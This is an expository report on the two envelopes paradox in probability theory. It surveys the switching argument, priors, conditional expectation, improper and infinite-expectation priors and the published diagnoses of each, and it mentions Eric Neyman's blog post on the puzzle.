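# Eric Neyman on the two envelopes problem

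## The puzzle and Eric Neyman's post about it

The two envelopes problem, also called the exchange paradox, is a puzzle in probability theory. A few lines of arithmetic seem to prove that you should always trade one sealed envelope for another, even though nothing distinguishes the two. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have argued about it in its present form since the late 1980s. Hardly any of them think the trade is worth making, but they disagree about what is wrong with the arithmetic, because each step looks correct.

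Someone puts money into two identical envelopes, twice as much in one as in the other, and seals them. You pick one at random. Before you open it, you may swap it for the other, and you keep whatever is in the envelope you end up with. Should you swap?

Let X be the smaller of the two amounts, so that the envelopes hold X and 2X. Let A be the amount in your envelope and B the amount in the other one. For example, if the envelopes hold $10 and $20, then X is 10, and either A is 10 and B is 20, or A is 20 and B is 10. Since you picked at random, each of these has probability 1/2, whatever the value of X.

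### The switching argument

The case for swapping rests on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a coin toss pays $12 on heads and $2 on tails, its expected value is (1/2)(12) + (1/2)(2) = $7. Over many tosses, the winnings average close to $7 per toss, which is why people use expected value to decide whether a bet is worth taking.

Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, a survey of the literature, breaks the argument into numbered steps. The first seven come to this:

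1. Call the amount in your envelope A.
2. You are as likely to have the smaller amount as the larger, so each has probability 1/2.
3. The amount in the other envelope, B, must be either 2A or A/2.
4. If yours is the smaller amount, B is 2A.
5. If yours is the larger amount, B is A/2.
6. So B is 2A with probability 1/2, and A/2 with probability 1/2.
7. The expected value of the other envelope is therefore (1/2)(2A) + (1/2)(A/2) = 1.25A.

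Step 8 draws the moral: 1.25A is more than A, so you gain on average by swapping.

The argument sounds even more convincing with a number in place of the letter. If your envelope holds $8, the other holds $16 or $4. By switching, you would gain $8 or lose $4, apparently at even odds, and most people would gladly take that bet. The average of $16 and $4 is $10, which is 1.25 times $8.

The argument doesn't require you to know that your sealed envelope holds $8. As Gill points out, you can imagine finding any amount you like. If swapping looks favourable for every amount you could imagine, you can swap without looking. The sealed version is odd because you have a reason to swap before you have learned anything. If you had seen the sum, it could have given you a reason, since a very small sum might suggest that you had the smaller envelope.

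### Why the conclusion cannot be right

If you take the advice and are then offered another swap before opening the new envelope, you can call its contents B and repeat the same steps. The envelope you gave away holds either 2B or B/2, with probability 1/2 each, so its expected value is 1.25B. By this reasoning you should swap back, then swap again, and so on without end. The remaining steps in Gill's list follow the argument to this point and end in a contradiction, since opening either envelope is plainly more sensible than swapping forever.

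According to the argument, each swap multiplies the value of what you hold by 1.25. After two swaps you have your original envelope back, which contains A, but the argument implies that it is worth 1.5625 times A. After ten swaps you hold the same envelope, and its implied value is about 9.3 times A. Anyone who believed the argument would keep paying a small fee for each swap.

Swapping gains you nothing on average. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, a swap is equally likely to gain you $10 or lose you $10. Each envelope is worth $15 on average. If the other envelope were worth a quarter more than yours, it would average $18.75, and the two together would average $33.75, but they hold only $30. The same reasoning works for any amounts X and 2X, since each envelope is worth 1.5X on average and the two together always hold 3X.

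Gill insists that the puzzle is to say what is wrong with the argument that ends in 1.25A, not to prove that swapping is pointless. That proof is one line long and nobody disputes it, but many writers of some standing have admitted that they could not say where the other argument fails. A second calculation that gives the right answer does not explain why the first is wrong.

In 1992 the logician Raymond Smullyan gave a version of the puzzle that does not use probability. If your envelope holds A and you swap, you will either gain A or lose A/2, so what you might gain is more than what you might lose. But the envelopes hold X and 2X, so you will either gain X or lose X, and what you might gain is equal to what you might lose. The two arguments describe the same swap, and their conclusions cannot both be right. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, then by the second argument $10 is at stake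 either way. The first argument is also right about each case separately. If you hold the $10, you gain $10, which is A, and if you hold the $20, you lose $10, which is A/2.

### Priors and conditional expected value

The puzzle does not specify how much money the envelopes are likely to contain, but anyone who plays will have some opinion, if only that a million dollars is less likely than twenty. A prior is that opinion in numbers, the probabilities you give to the possible values of X before you see any money.

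Suppose you know the person who filled the envelopes and are sure that the smaller amount is either $4 or $8. You have no reason to favor either amount, so your prior gives each a probability of 1/2. The coin that decides which envelope you get splits each case in two, so there are four equally likely possibilities.

| X | A (yours) | B (the other) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1/4 |
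| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 1/4 |

The expected value of A is the average of 4, 8, 8 and 16, which is $9. The expected value of B is the average of 8, 4, 16 and 8, which is also $9. So before you look, neither envelope is the better choice.

A conditional expected value is an expected value calculated by supposing that some fact is known. If A is $8, only the two middle rows of the table are possible. They are still equally likely, so B is either $4 or $16, with probability 1/2 each. The conditional expected value of B given that A is $8 is therefore $10, which is 1.25 times $8, as in step 7 of the switching argument.

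The calculation in step 7 is therefore correct for some priors and amounts. With this prior, a player who opened the envelope and found $8 should swap. But the switching argument requires the calculation to be correct for every amount your envelope might contain, and it is much harder to determine whether any set of beliefs about X could support that.

Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about what a prior is. To a frequentist, probabilities describe how often things happen, so X must come from a real process, such as an organiser who runs the game many times and draws a new smaller amount each time according to a fixed rule. To a Bayesian, probabilities can describe a person's beliefs, so the smaller amount may be a single sum that somebody sealed up yesterday, and the prior records how unsure you are about it. Gill observes that this disagreement makes no difference to the mathematics of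 the puzzle. Both start with a probability distribution for X, toss a fair coin to decide which envelope is yours, and then follow the same rules. This includes the case where X is a fixed number, which has a prior probability of 1.

### Neckties, wallets and envelopes

The puzzle began as a story about neckties told by Maurice Kraitchik, a Belgian mathematician and populariser. Two men have each been given a necktie by their wives for Christmas. Over drinks, they bet on whose is cheaper, and the man with the more expensive tie must give it to the other. Each man reasons that he is as likely to win as to lose, and that if he loses, he loses the value of his own tie, but if he wins, he gains a tie worth more than that. Each concludes that the bet favours him. Gill traces the story to the 1953 edition of Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* and leaves open whether the 1943 edition already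 had it.

In a 1982 book, the American mathematical puzzle writer Martin Gardner replaced the neckties with wallets. The version with envelopes appeared in 1988 and 1989, in papers by Sandy Zabell and Barry Nalebuff and in another book by Gardner. Zabell, who named this family of puzzles the "exchange paradox", had heard the problem from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation. Nalebuff heard it from the economist Hal Varian, who had heard it from Zabell.

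Kraitchik's version involves no doubling, so the figure 1.25 never appears. The bettor reasons only that he would win more than he would lose. This suggests that the paradox has little to do with the particular numbers in the envelope version. The symmetric versions all have two interchangeable positions and a player in one of them who measures both the possible gain and the possible loss against what he already has.

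Nalebuff also wrote about an asymmetric version, which shows how much the switching argument depends on how the envelopes are filled. Someone puts money into one envelope and gives it to Ali, then tosses a coin to decide whether the second envelope, which goes to Baba, will hold twice as much or half as much. If Ali's envelope holds $10, Baba's holds $20 or $5, an average of $12.50. If Ali knows the procedure, he can correctly use the switching argument to conclude that Baba's envelope is worth, on average, 1.25 times his own. Baba would be wrong to make the same argument about Ali's envelope. In the standard puzzle, both amounts are set before chance decides which envelope you get, so neither holder has Ali's advantage.

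### Eric Neyman

Eric Neyman is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, working toward an algorithm that learns explanations of surprising behaviour in neural networks. Before that, he earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Columbia University under Tim Roughgarden. His thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, is about reasoning under uncertainty despite obstacles such as limited information, limited computing power, or experts with their own motives for what they report. He writes a blog called Unexpected Values, which he describes as covering mathematics, philosophy, puzzles, statistics and elections, among other interests. The text of his post on the two envelopes problem was not available for this report, so the arguments here come from other writers or from plain mathematics.

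## Which step of the switching argument fails

The expected value in steps 6 and 7 of the switching argument is ambiguous. It could be the overall expected value of B, averaged over the cases where you hold the smaller and the larger amount, or the conditional expected value of B, given that your envelope holds a particular amount. Gill thinks we can only guess which one the argument's inventor meant. Philosophers tend to assume the overall expected value and statisticians the conditional one. On the philosophers' reading, step 7 uses the right probabilities but the wrong amounts, while on the statisticians' reading it uses the right amounts but the wrong probabilities.

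### If A is an unknown quantity

The expected value of B is the average of its expected values in two cases, each with probability 1/2. If your envelope holds the smaller amount, B is twice A, so its expected value is twice the expected value of A in that case. If your envelope holds the larger amount, B is half of A, so its expected value is half the expected value of A in that case. Step 7 uses the same letter A for both expected values of A, which is a mistake because you should expect less money in your envelope if you know that it holds the smaller amount.

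This diagnosis comes from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Josh Dever, whose paper *The Two Envelope Paradox* illustrates it with a choice of two wagers on an envelope that is equally likely to hold $1, $2, $10 or $20. The first wager pays double the contents if the envelope holds $1 or $2, and just the contents otherwise. The second pays double only if it holds $10 or $20. If you call the contents V, each wager pays V half the time and 2V half the time, so they seem equally good. But the first wager's payoffs are $2, $4, $10 and $20, which average $9, while the second's are $1, $2, $20 and $40, which average $15.75. Doubling a large sum adds more than doubling a small one, and describing the payoffs only as V or 2V leaves out which sums are doubled.

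The general rule appears in a more technical paper. Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, divide the possibilities into cases E₁, E₂ and so on, and require the variable V to have the same conditional expected value in all of them:

E(V | Eᵢ) = E(V | Eⱼ) for every i and j.

They call this the constant conditional expectation constraint. They also require the payoff in each case to be a linear function of V, such as 2V or V + 3. A payoff of V squared does not qualify, because the average of the squares is generally not the square of the average. Doubling and halving are linear, so the switching argument violates only the constraint on expected values.

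The constraint explains why the same arithmetic is sometimes correct. Suppose a sealed envelope holds an unknown sum V, and you can keep it or bet it on a fair coin, which doubles it on heads and halves it on tails. The bet is worth 1.25V on average, because you expect the same V whether the coin lands heads or tails. Now let W be the sum you would receive from the bet. Keeping the money would give you W/2 if the coin lands heads and 2W if it lands tails, which seems to make keeping it worth 1.25W. This second calculation is wrong because W is on average four times as large after heads as after tails. Ali can correctly use the switching argument and Baba can't, because Ali's sum corresponds to V and Baba's to W.

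The variable can be related to the cases. An earlier, often cited 1994 solution by Frank Jackson, Peter Menzies and Graham Oppy allowed step 7 only if the other envelope was equally likely to hold double or half for every possible amount in yours. Schwitzgebel and Dever think this is too strict, and one of their examples shows why. You toss a coin. On heads, you draw a card marked 0, 2 or 4 and win half its number in dollars. On tails, you draw a card marked 1 or 3 and win its number plus two. The card's number, V, averages 2 either way, so you can write the value of the game as (1/2)(V/2) + (1/2)(V + 2) = 0.75V + 1, substitute 2 for V, and get the correct answer, $2.50. This works even though you can tell from the card how the coin landed, since an even number means heads.

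In the two envelopes problem, the expected value of A is E(X) if you have the smaller amount and 2E(X) if you have the larger. Putting each into its proper place in step 7 gives

E(B) = (1/2) × 2E(X) + (1/2) × (1/2) × 2E(X) = 1.5E(X).

The expected value of your own envelope is (1/2)E(X) + (1/2) × 2E(X), which is also 1.5E(X).

A blog post, *Expected Value and the Two Envelope Problem* (2011), compares the switching argument with the calculation using X and 2X, and asks whether there is any reason to prefer the second besides its more sensible answer. Schwitzgebel and Dever's constraint provides one. X, unlike A, has the same expected value in both cases, because the random choice of envelope does not affect the amount in the smaller one. Schwitzgebel and Dever assume that these expected values are finite.

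Gill agrees that the diagnosis is correct and intuitive, but he considers it "very far fetched" as an account of what the argument's inventor meant. The answer is expressed in terms of the amount in your own envelope, which suggests that the inventor was asking what B is worth given A. Gill admits that ordinary readers often take the argument the philosophers' way. The puzzle's wording doesn't settle which reading the inventor intended, and the calculation is wrong on either one.

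Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, finds two technical problems with a similar rule that the philosopher Anna Mahtani proposed in 2024. First, whether a variable passes the test depends on how you divide up the cases, and every variable passes if you treat all the possibilities as one case. Second, the rule allows the switching argument when A has an infinite expected value in both cases, because the two expected values then count as equal. Schwitzgebel and Dever assume finite values, which avoids the second problem but not the first.

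### If A is a definite amount

If A is instead a definite amount a, such as $8, whether or not you have looked in the envelope, then the amounts in step 7, $16 and $4, are right. The mistake is to keep the probabilities at 1/2. You had an even chance of picking the smaller amount, whatever X is. But the chance that you hold the smaller amount may be different given that A is $8, because some amounts are more likely to be the smaller of a pair than the larger.

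Suppose that X comes from a list of possible amounts, and write p(x) for your prior probability that X is x. Your envelope can hold a in two ways:

- X is a, and you picked the smaller amount. This has probability p(a)/2.
- X is a/2, and you picked the larger amount. This has probability p(a/2)/2.

To find the probability that yours is the smaller, divide the probability of the first way by the sum of both. The halves cancel, which leaves

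P(A is the smaller | A = a) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(a/2)).

If your envelope holds $a, the probability that the other holds $2a is 1/2 only if p(a) and p(a/2) are equal, where p(x) is the probability that the smaller amount is $x. For a = 8, you would have to think that the envelopes were as likely to hold $4 and $8 as $8 and $16.

Call this probability q. If you swap, you gain a with probability q and lose a/2 with probability 1 − q, so your expected gain is

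qa − (1 − q)(a/2) = a(3q − 1)/2.

This is positive exactly when q is more than 1/3. Substituting the formula above for q gives the condition p(a) > p(a/2)/2, which Ackermans also proves. You should therefore swap $8 if you think the pair $8 and $16 is more than half as likely as the pair $4 and $8, even if it is the less likely of the two.

Gill shows that both diagnoses identify the same false assumption. On the philosophers' reading, the argument assumes that the amount in your envelope, A, is independent of whether it is the smaller one. On the statisticians' reading, it assumes that whether A is the smaller one is independent of the amount. Independence is symmetric, so these are the same assumption, and Gill proves that it is false for every prior whose probabilities add up to 1. When A is larger than the amount in the other envelope, B, the average of A is greater than the average of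 B. Since the envelopes are interchangeable, the average of B when B is smaller equals the average of A when A is smaller. A is therefore greater on average when it is the larger amount than when it is the smaller, so its value can't be independent of which it is.

That proof works only if the averages are finite. To cover the remaining priors, Gill first applies a function such as the arctangent to both amounts, which keeps them within a bounded range without changing which is larger. The probability of 1/2 in step 6 therefore can't be right for every amount your envelope might hold.

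### An example with four amounts

Let X be $1, $2, $4 or $8, with probability 1/4 each. Your envelope can then hold any of five amounts.

| Amount in yours (a) | Probability that A = a | Probability that yours is the smaller | Expected value of B | Expected gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/8 | 1 | $2 | +$1 |
| $2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | $2.50 | +$0.50 |
| $4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | $5 | +$1 |
| $8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | $10 | +$2 |
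| $16 | 1/8 | 0 | $8 | −$8 |

Step 7 is correct when your envelope holds $2, $4 or $8, which happens three quarters of the time. When it holds $1, the step's estimate is too low, because the other envelope must hold $2. When it holds $16, the step gives $20, which is far too high, because the other envelope must hold $8.

The overall expected gain from swapping is the sum of each gain multiplied by its probability: 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. Swapping is favourable at four of the five amounts, but the loss at $16 cancels those gains.

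A longer list makes the loss rarer but also larger. If X is equally likely to be any of the ten amounts $1, $2, $4, and so on up to $512, swapping has a positive expected gain 19 times in 20. The rest of the time, your envelope holds $1,024 and swapping costs you $512. The gains and the loss still cancel exactly on average, but someone who played this game only a few times could easily come to believe the switching argument.

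An amount can be worth keeping even if it isn't the largest possible. Suppose X is either $1 or $4, with equal probability. If you find $2, it must be the larger amount in its pair, so you should keep it, but if you find $4, it must be the smaller, so you should swap. Gill notes that there is typically a threshold above which you should not swap, but that "all kinds of strange things can happen".

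### Opening the envelope

If your envelope is sealed, you have to swap in all five rows of the table or in none, and your average is $5.625 either way. If you open it first, you can swap when you find $8 or less and keep the $16, which raises your average to $6.625. The extra dollar comes entirely from the one time in eight that you find $16 and avoid a bad swap.

A player who finds $8 has a good reason to swap, but had none before looking in the envelope. Imagining each possible amount in turn wouldn't have given the player a reason, because swapping isn't favourable for all of them.

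Depending on the prior, the expected gain can be much smaller than 25 per cent. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) describes a game show whose maximum prize is equally likely to be any whole number of millions from 10 to 25. The host draws a prize at random between zero and that maximum, puts it in one envelope and puts half of it in the other. Alice opens an envelope and finds 8 million. According to step 7, the other envelope is worth 10 million on average, but the correct figure is about 8.06 million. Every possible maximum allows a prize of 8 million, but only those of 16 million or more allow a prize of 16 million, so Alice probably has the larger envelope. The chance that she has the smaller one is about 34 per cent, just above the one in three at which swapping breaks even. She should therefore swap, but her expected gain is only about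 60,000.

Spanos (2026), in *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum*, objects to defining B from the amount in A. A single amount a leads to both a/2 and 2a, so B is not a function of A, and Spanos concludes that the usual calculation doesn't give B a proper probability distribution. He starts instead from two fixed but unknown amounts and finds that the envelopes are equally valuable on average, which is correct if they are sealed. But B doesn't have to be a function of A to have a conditional expected value. A joint distribution for the two amounts is enough, and a prior for X provides one, as in the table. Spanos also says that a player who opens an envelope and finds $40 should be indifferent to switching. In the four-amount game, a player who found $1 and followed this advice might pass up a guaranteed gain of $1.

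Looking in your envelope can help even if you have no prior. In Blackwell's bet, you draw a random number from a distribution that gives some probability to every range of positive amounts, and pretend that it is the amount in the other envelope. You swap if it is more than you have, and otherwise keep what you have. If the number falls between the two amounts, you always end up with the larger one. If it falls outside them, you swap or keep regardless of which envelope you hold, so your chance stays at 1/2. *Blackwells Demon* (2026) calculates your overall chance of ending up with the larger amount as 1/2 plus half the probability that the number falls between the two. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20 and that probability is 10 per cent, your chance is 55 per cent, and you average $15.50 instead of $15. The advantage is always positive, but you can't know its size without knowing the amounts.

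### Ackermans's classification

Ackermans distinguishes four versions of the switching argument and argues that they fail for different reasons. Some contain a formal mistake, such as using one symbol for two things. Some don't account for uncertainty or variation in a unit of measurement. The rest rely on an invalid rule for making decisions.

| Version | How it treats the amount in your envelope | Why it fails |
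|---|---|---|
| Naive | As a number that is both the actual amount and its expected value | An unopened envelope's expected value is not, in general, the amount inside it |
| Ratio | As a unit of measurement that differs from case to case | The unit is larger when you lose than when you win |
| Impoverished sample space | As a fixed but unknown unit, with only two possibilities for the other envelope | It leaves out your uncertainty about the size of the unit |
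| Infinite | As each possible amount in turn, under a prior with an infinite expected value | In four of its five variants, the decision rule is questionable; the fifth contains a formal mistake |

The philosophers' reading is the ratio version, and Ackermans cites Schwitzgebel and Dever as an apparent source for it. In units of A, your envelope holds 1 unit and the other holds either 2 units or half a unit, which correctly average to 1.25. But, as in Smullyan's version of the puzzle, the one unit you might gain and the half unit you might lose are the same sum of money. The averages of B/A and A/B are both 1.25, so neither is a reason to swap.

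Ackermans replaces Mahtani's rule with a condition he calls ratio commensurability. You can safely compare A/Z with B/Z if you can divide the possibilities into cases where both ratios are constant and Z has the same finite, non-zero expected value in every case. A itself does not meet this condition as a choice of Z, but the total amount of money, A + B, does whenever its expected value is finite. Each envelope holds one third or two thirds of the total with equal probability, so each averages half of it.

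The closest of the four versions to the statisticians' reading, though not an exact match, is the impoverished sample space, where you hold the amount in your envelope fixed without knowing it and consider only whether the other holds double or half. Jackson, Menzies and Oppy reject the probability of 1/2 in this version, and Ackermans defends it. The four-amount game suggests that they disagree mostly about what the probability refers to. The chance that your envelope holds the smaller amount is 1 if it holds $1, 1/2 if it holds $2, $4 or $8, and 0 if it holds $16. The weighted average of these chances is 1/2. So 1/2 is right for "whatever amount I happen to have", but wrong for $1 or $16 in particular.

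Ackermans points out that leaving possibilities out is often harmless. Someone who wants to know only whether the President of the European Commission is a woman can ignore who the president is. In the envelope problem, the missing information is how much money you have, and the size of every gain and loss depends on it.

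## Priors under which swapping always looks better

The switching argument assumes that, whatever your envelope holds, the other is equally likely to hold double or half. This requires p(a) and p(a/2) to be equal for every amount a you might find, by the formula for the probability that yours is the smaller amount. So $8 must be as likely as $4 to be the smaller amount, $4 as likely as $2, $16 as likely as $8, and so on in both directions. The list of possible amounts can't end, because anyone who found the largest would know that the other envelope held half as much, and anyone who found the smallest would know that the other held double.

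### Equal weight on every power of two

A prior that meets this requirement must give the same weight to every power of two, including 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If that weight is zero, the weights add up to zero, and if it is positive, they add up to infinity. Probabilities must add up to 1, so no probability distribution meets the switching argument's requirement. Statisticians call a set of weights with an infinite total an improper prior.

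If X can be any positive amount, the prior is a density, a curve whose area over a range is the probability of that range. An amount between $8 and $8.10 is the larger of its pair when X is between $4 and $4.05, a range only half as wide. For that amount to be equally likely to be the larger or the smaller, the density at $4 must be twice the density at $8. A density proportional to 1/x has this property at every amount. But the area under 1/x is the same between 4 and 8 as between 8 and 16, and there are infinitely many such doublings, so the total area is infinite too.

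The factor of two is easy to miss. The philosopher David Chalmers found that a published proof by Castell and Batens had left it out. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox: A Complete Analysis?* (1994), he gives the example of a smaller amount that is equally likely to be anything up to $1,000. A player who finds about $100 is then twice as likely to gain by swapping as to lose. Gill complains that several well-known writers thought the switching argument needed X to be uniformly distributed, when it needs the logarithm of X to be.

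Gill also thinks it is too easy to dismiss the argument just because the prior is improper. Someone who knew nothing about X would know nothing about 2X or 3X either, so the same prior should describe all three. Only a density proportional to 1/x stays the same when you multiply X by any positive number. The argument's inventor may have been trying to express complete ignorance, which standard probability theory cannot represent exactly.

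It can represent something close, such as the last section's lists of equally likely amounts. If X can be any of k amounts, from $1 up to $2^(k−1), your envelope holds the largest possible amount, $2^k, with probability 1/(2k), and swapping it loses you $2^(k−1). The loss times its probability is $2^(k−2)/k, which exactly cancels the probability-weighted gains from swapping at all the smaller amounts.

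| k | Largest amount | Chance that you hold it | Loss if you swap it | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $16 | 1 in 8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | $1,024 | 1 in 20 | $512 | $25.60 |
| 20 | $1,048,576 | 1 in 40 | $524,288 | $13,107.20 |

As k grows, the loss becomes rarer, but its effect on the average gets larger. The improper prior has no largest amount, so the loss disappears and all the gains remain.

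### A proper prior that favours swapping at every amount

Ruling out improper priors doesn't defeat the switching argument, because swapping can be favourable at less than even odds. As the last section showed, you need only a better than one in three chance that yours is the smaller amount. Broome (1995), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, described proper priors that meet this condition at every amount. Clark and Shackel (2000), in a paper also called *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, quote one of them:

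P(X = 2^n) = 2^n / 3^(n+1), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 4/27, and so on, with each probability two thirds of the one before. The probabilities add up to 1. You could produce this prior by starting with $1, repeatedly flipping a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3, and doubling the amount for every tail before the first head.

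If your envelope holds $1, the other must hold $2. If it holds any larger amount a, then p(a) is two thirds of p(a/2), so the probability that yours is the smaller is

(2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 2/5.

The other envelope is therefore worth (2/5)(2a) + (3/5)(a/2) = 1.1a on average, so a player who finds $8 can expect $8.80 from the other envelope. Step 6 of the switching argument is still wrong, since the probability that the other envelope holds twice as much is 2/5, not 1/2, but the argument's conclusion seems to hold with 1.1 in place of 1.25.

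Other priors have the same property. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, uses a family of priors in which each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before. Any fraction between 1/2 and 1 makes swapping favourable at every amount. Chalmers gives a continuous example, a density proportional to x^(−1.5) above some minimum, under which the expected value of the other envelope is at least 1.12 times the amount in yours.

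### Why the expected value has to be infinite

Under Broome's prior, the smaller amount is usually modest. It is $1 or $2 more than half the time, and exceeds $1,000 less than 2 per cent of the time. Yet its expected value is

(1/3)(1) + (2/9)(2) + (4/27)(4) + (8/81)(8) + … = 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + 64/81 + …

The amounts double at each step while their probabilities fall by only a third, so each term is a third larger than the one before and the sum is infinite.

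Every prior that favours swapping at all amounts has an infinite expected value. The proof uses the law of iterated expectations, the rule that averaging the conditional expected values gives back the overall expected value, when that value is well defined:

1. Suppose that E(B | A = a) is greater than a for every amount a.
2. Average both sides over the possible values of A, weighting each by its probability. By the law of iterated expectations, the left side becomes E(B). The right side becomes E(A).
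3. If these averages are finite, E(B) is therefore greater than E(A).
4. But you picked your envelope at random, so A and B have the same distribution, and E(A) equals E(B).

A finite number can't be greater than itself, so the supposition is false for every prior with a finite expected value. If the expected values are infinite, neither is greater, so step 3 doesn't follow.

Ackermans proves the same result more directly. For swapping to be favourable at every amount, each time X doubles, its probability must be more than half what it was before. So the product of amount and probability never falls below its starting value, and infinitely many of these products add up to infinity.

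An infinite range of amounts isn't enough to produce the paradox. In one of Clark and Shackel's examples, the smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/2, and 2^n with probability (1/3)^n for every n from 1 upwards. There is no largest amount, but your envelope has an expected value of $3.75. You gain on average by swapping if you find $1 or $2, and lose on average if you find anything larger. Weighted by probability, the two gains are 1/4 and 1/12, and the infinitely many losses add up to −1/3, so they cancel the gains.

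### Three totals for the same gains

With Broome's prior, you can try to calculate the overall expected gain from swapping by listing every possible outcome. The envelopes hold $1 and $2 with probability 1/3, so you gain $1 with probability 1/6 and lose $1 with probability 1/6. They hold $2 and $4 with probability 2/9, so you gain or lose $2 with probability 1/9 each. Multiplying each gain or loss by its probability gives the series

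1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + 32/81 − 32/81 + …

The total depends on how you group the terms.

| Grouping | The series | Total |
|---|---|---|
| By pair of envelopes | (1/6 − 1/6) + (2/9 − 2/9) + (8/27 − 8/27) + … | 0 |
| By A, the amount in yours | 1/6 + (−1/6 + 2/9) + (−2/9 + 8/27) + … | +∞ |
| By B, the amount in the other | −1/6 + (1/6 − 2/9) + (2/9 − 8/27) + … | −∞ |

The switching argument uses the second grouping. Each bracket contains the outcomes in which your envelope holds a particular amount, and the sum in each bracket is positive. The third grouping is the same argument from the point of view of someone holding the other envelope.

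Wherever you stop adding in the second grouping, you have counted one gain without its matching loss. If you stop after A = 8, you have counted the chance of swapping $8 for $16 but not the equally likely chance of swapping $16 for $8. In the game with k equally likely values, that loss made up the whole last row, but here it is always in the next bracket. When the expected value of X is finite, the unmatched gain shrinks towards zero as you add more brackets, so the groupings agree. Under Broome's prior, it grows by a third with each bracket.

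### What to make of an infinite expected value

In his 1994 paper, Chalmers treated the infinite expected value as a full resolution of the paradox. If E(A) and E(B) are both infinite, each can be 1.1 times the other without contradiction. Any sum you find is finite, so it always falls short of the expected value. He never published the paper, partly because he came to think it resolved the numerical contradiction but not the question of what a player should do.

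Clark and Shackel argue that rejecting infinite expected values isn't enough either. They use a prior in which X is $1 with probability 1/6, and

P(X = 2^n) = P(X = 2^(n−1))/2 + (1/4)^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Each probability is more than half of the one before, so swapping is favourable at every amount and X has an infinite expected value. But if you group the gains by A, the running totals are 1/12, 1/3, 11/24, 25/48 and so on, approaching 7/12, or about 58 cents. Grouping by B gives −7/12, and grouping by pair gives 0. Rejecting infinite totals therefore still leaves three finite ones to choose from. Clark and Shackel choose zero, because only the grouping by pair matches each gain with its equally likely loss wherever you stop adding.

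Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, reply that none of the three is the expected gain. In standard decision theory, they say, an expected value over infinitely many outcomes exists only if the series converges absolutely, meaning that it has a finite total even when you count every loss as a gain. Otherwise you can make it add up to any number by rearranging the terms, and the game doesn't determine which order to use. They also argue that if symmetry justifies pairing gains with losses, it already shows that the envelopes are equally good, so the calculation is unnecessary.

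Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, answer that ordinary convergence is enough and that economists routinely calculate expected values by grouping outcomes. The definition Ackermans uses supports Meacham and Weisberg on this point, because it leaves an expected value undefined whenever the total gains and total losses are both infinite, as they are here.

Clark and Shackel's other reply uses a variant of the game in which someone fills your envelope first, then puts double or half as much into the other, with odds that depend on your amount. They think you should swap in this variant, for an average gain of 7/12, but be indifferent in the original. In their view, the correct grouping depends on how the amounts came about. They compare this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act on what your choice reveals or only on what it causes. But they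 set the odds so that every combination of amounts has the same probability in both games. Your choice neither affects the amounts nor reveals anything about them in either game, so it is hard to see why the order of filling should matter to a player who only wants the money.

Norton had already argued that the expected gain has no value, and he treats even the total of zero as an illusion created by the grouping. In *Paradoxes For Probability*, a set of lecture notes, he still concludes that each player's gain from swapping is zero. He reasons that both players must gain equally, because their positions are the same, and that their gains must add up to zero, because no money enters the game. This seems the most secure way to reach the answer, since it doesn't depend on a series that has no total. Ackermans proves a compatible result, that if the expected gain has a value, it is zero.

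### From every amount to no amount in particular

You can want to swap whatever amount you find and yet have no reason to swap before looking. This seems odd even if the expected gain is undefined, but Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, shows with a simpler game that it can happen. For each of two envelopes, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and puts in 2^n dollars, where n is the number of tosses. This is the payoff of the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, and its expected value is infinite. Whatever you find in one envelope is finite, so you would want to swap it for the other, which still has infinite expected value. But the two envelopes are equivalent before you look.

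Chalmers concludes that the dominance principle is not valid in general. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option whatever the value of some unknown quantity, you should prefer it without knowing the value. He argues that in the two envelopes problem, if the expected value is finite, swapping isn't favourable at every amount. If it is infinite, swapping may be favourable at every amount, but it doesn't follow that you should swap a sealed envelope. He leaves open exactly when dominance can be trusted.

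Ackermans extends this to other decision rules. Averaging the gains by A tells you how much you can expect to want to swap after looking, which is different from what you gain by swapping now. To get from one to the other you need a further principle, such as that the value you place on an option today should match the value you expect to place on it later, or that you should avoid a choice you are certain to regret. With Broome's prior, following either principle means swapping a sealed envelope for an identical one and then swapping it back, even though both principles sound reasonable.

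Clark and Shackel go further and advise a player who has opened an envelope to be indifferent, unless it holds the minimum. Meacham and Weisberg disagree, and their argument is stronger. If you find $8, the other envelope holds either $4 or $16, and its expected value under Broome's prior is $8.80. Norton points out that if you played many times and looked only at the games in which you found $8, swapping would gain you about 80 cents per game.

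You can turn this into a profitable policy if you set a limit above which you keep what you have. If you swap whenever you find $512 or less, your expected gain under Broome's prior is $2.22 per game. If you raise the limit to $524,288, it is $39.42. A higher limit is always better, but with no limit you exchange one envelope for another with the same distribution, and the advantage disappears. The policies with a limit work because they avoid the largest losses.

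Repeated play doesn't settle whether always swapping helps. After any number of games, a player who always swaps is exactly as likely to be $1,000 ahead as $1,000 behind, and the same is true of any other sum. Norton proves that the average gain or loss per game doesn't settle down as the number of games grows, as averages usually do. In the long run, the chance that its size exceeds any given figure, however large, is more than one half, because a single enormous win or loss eventually outweighs all the other results.

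### Close to the improper prior

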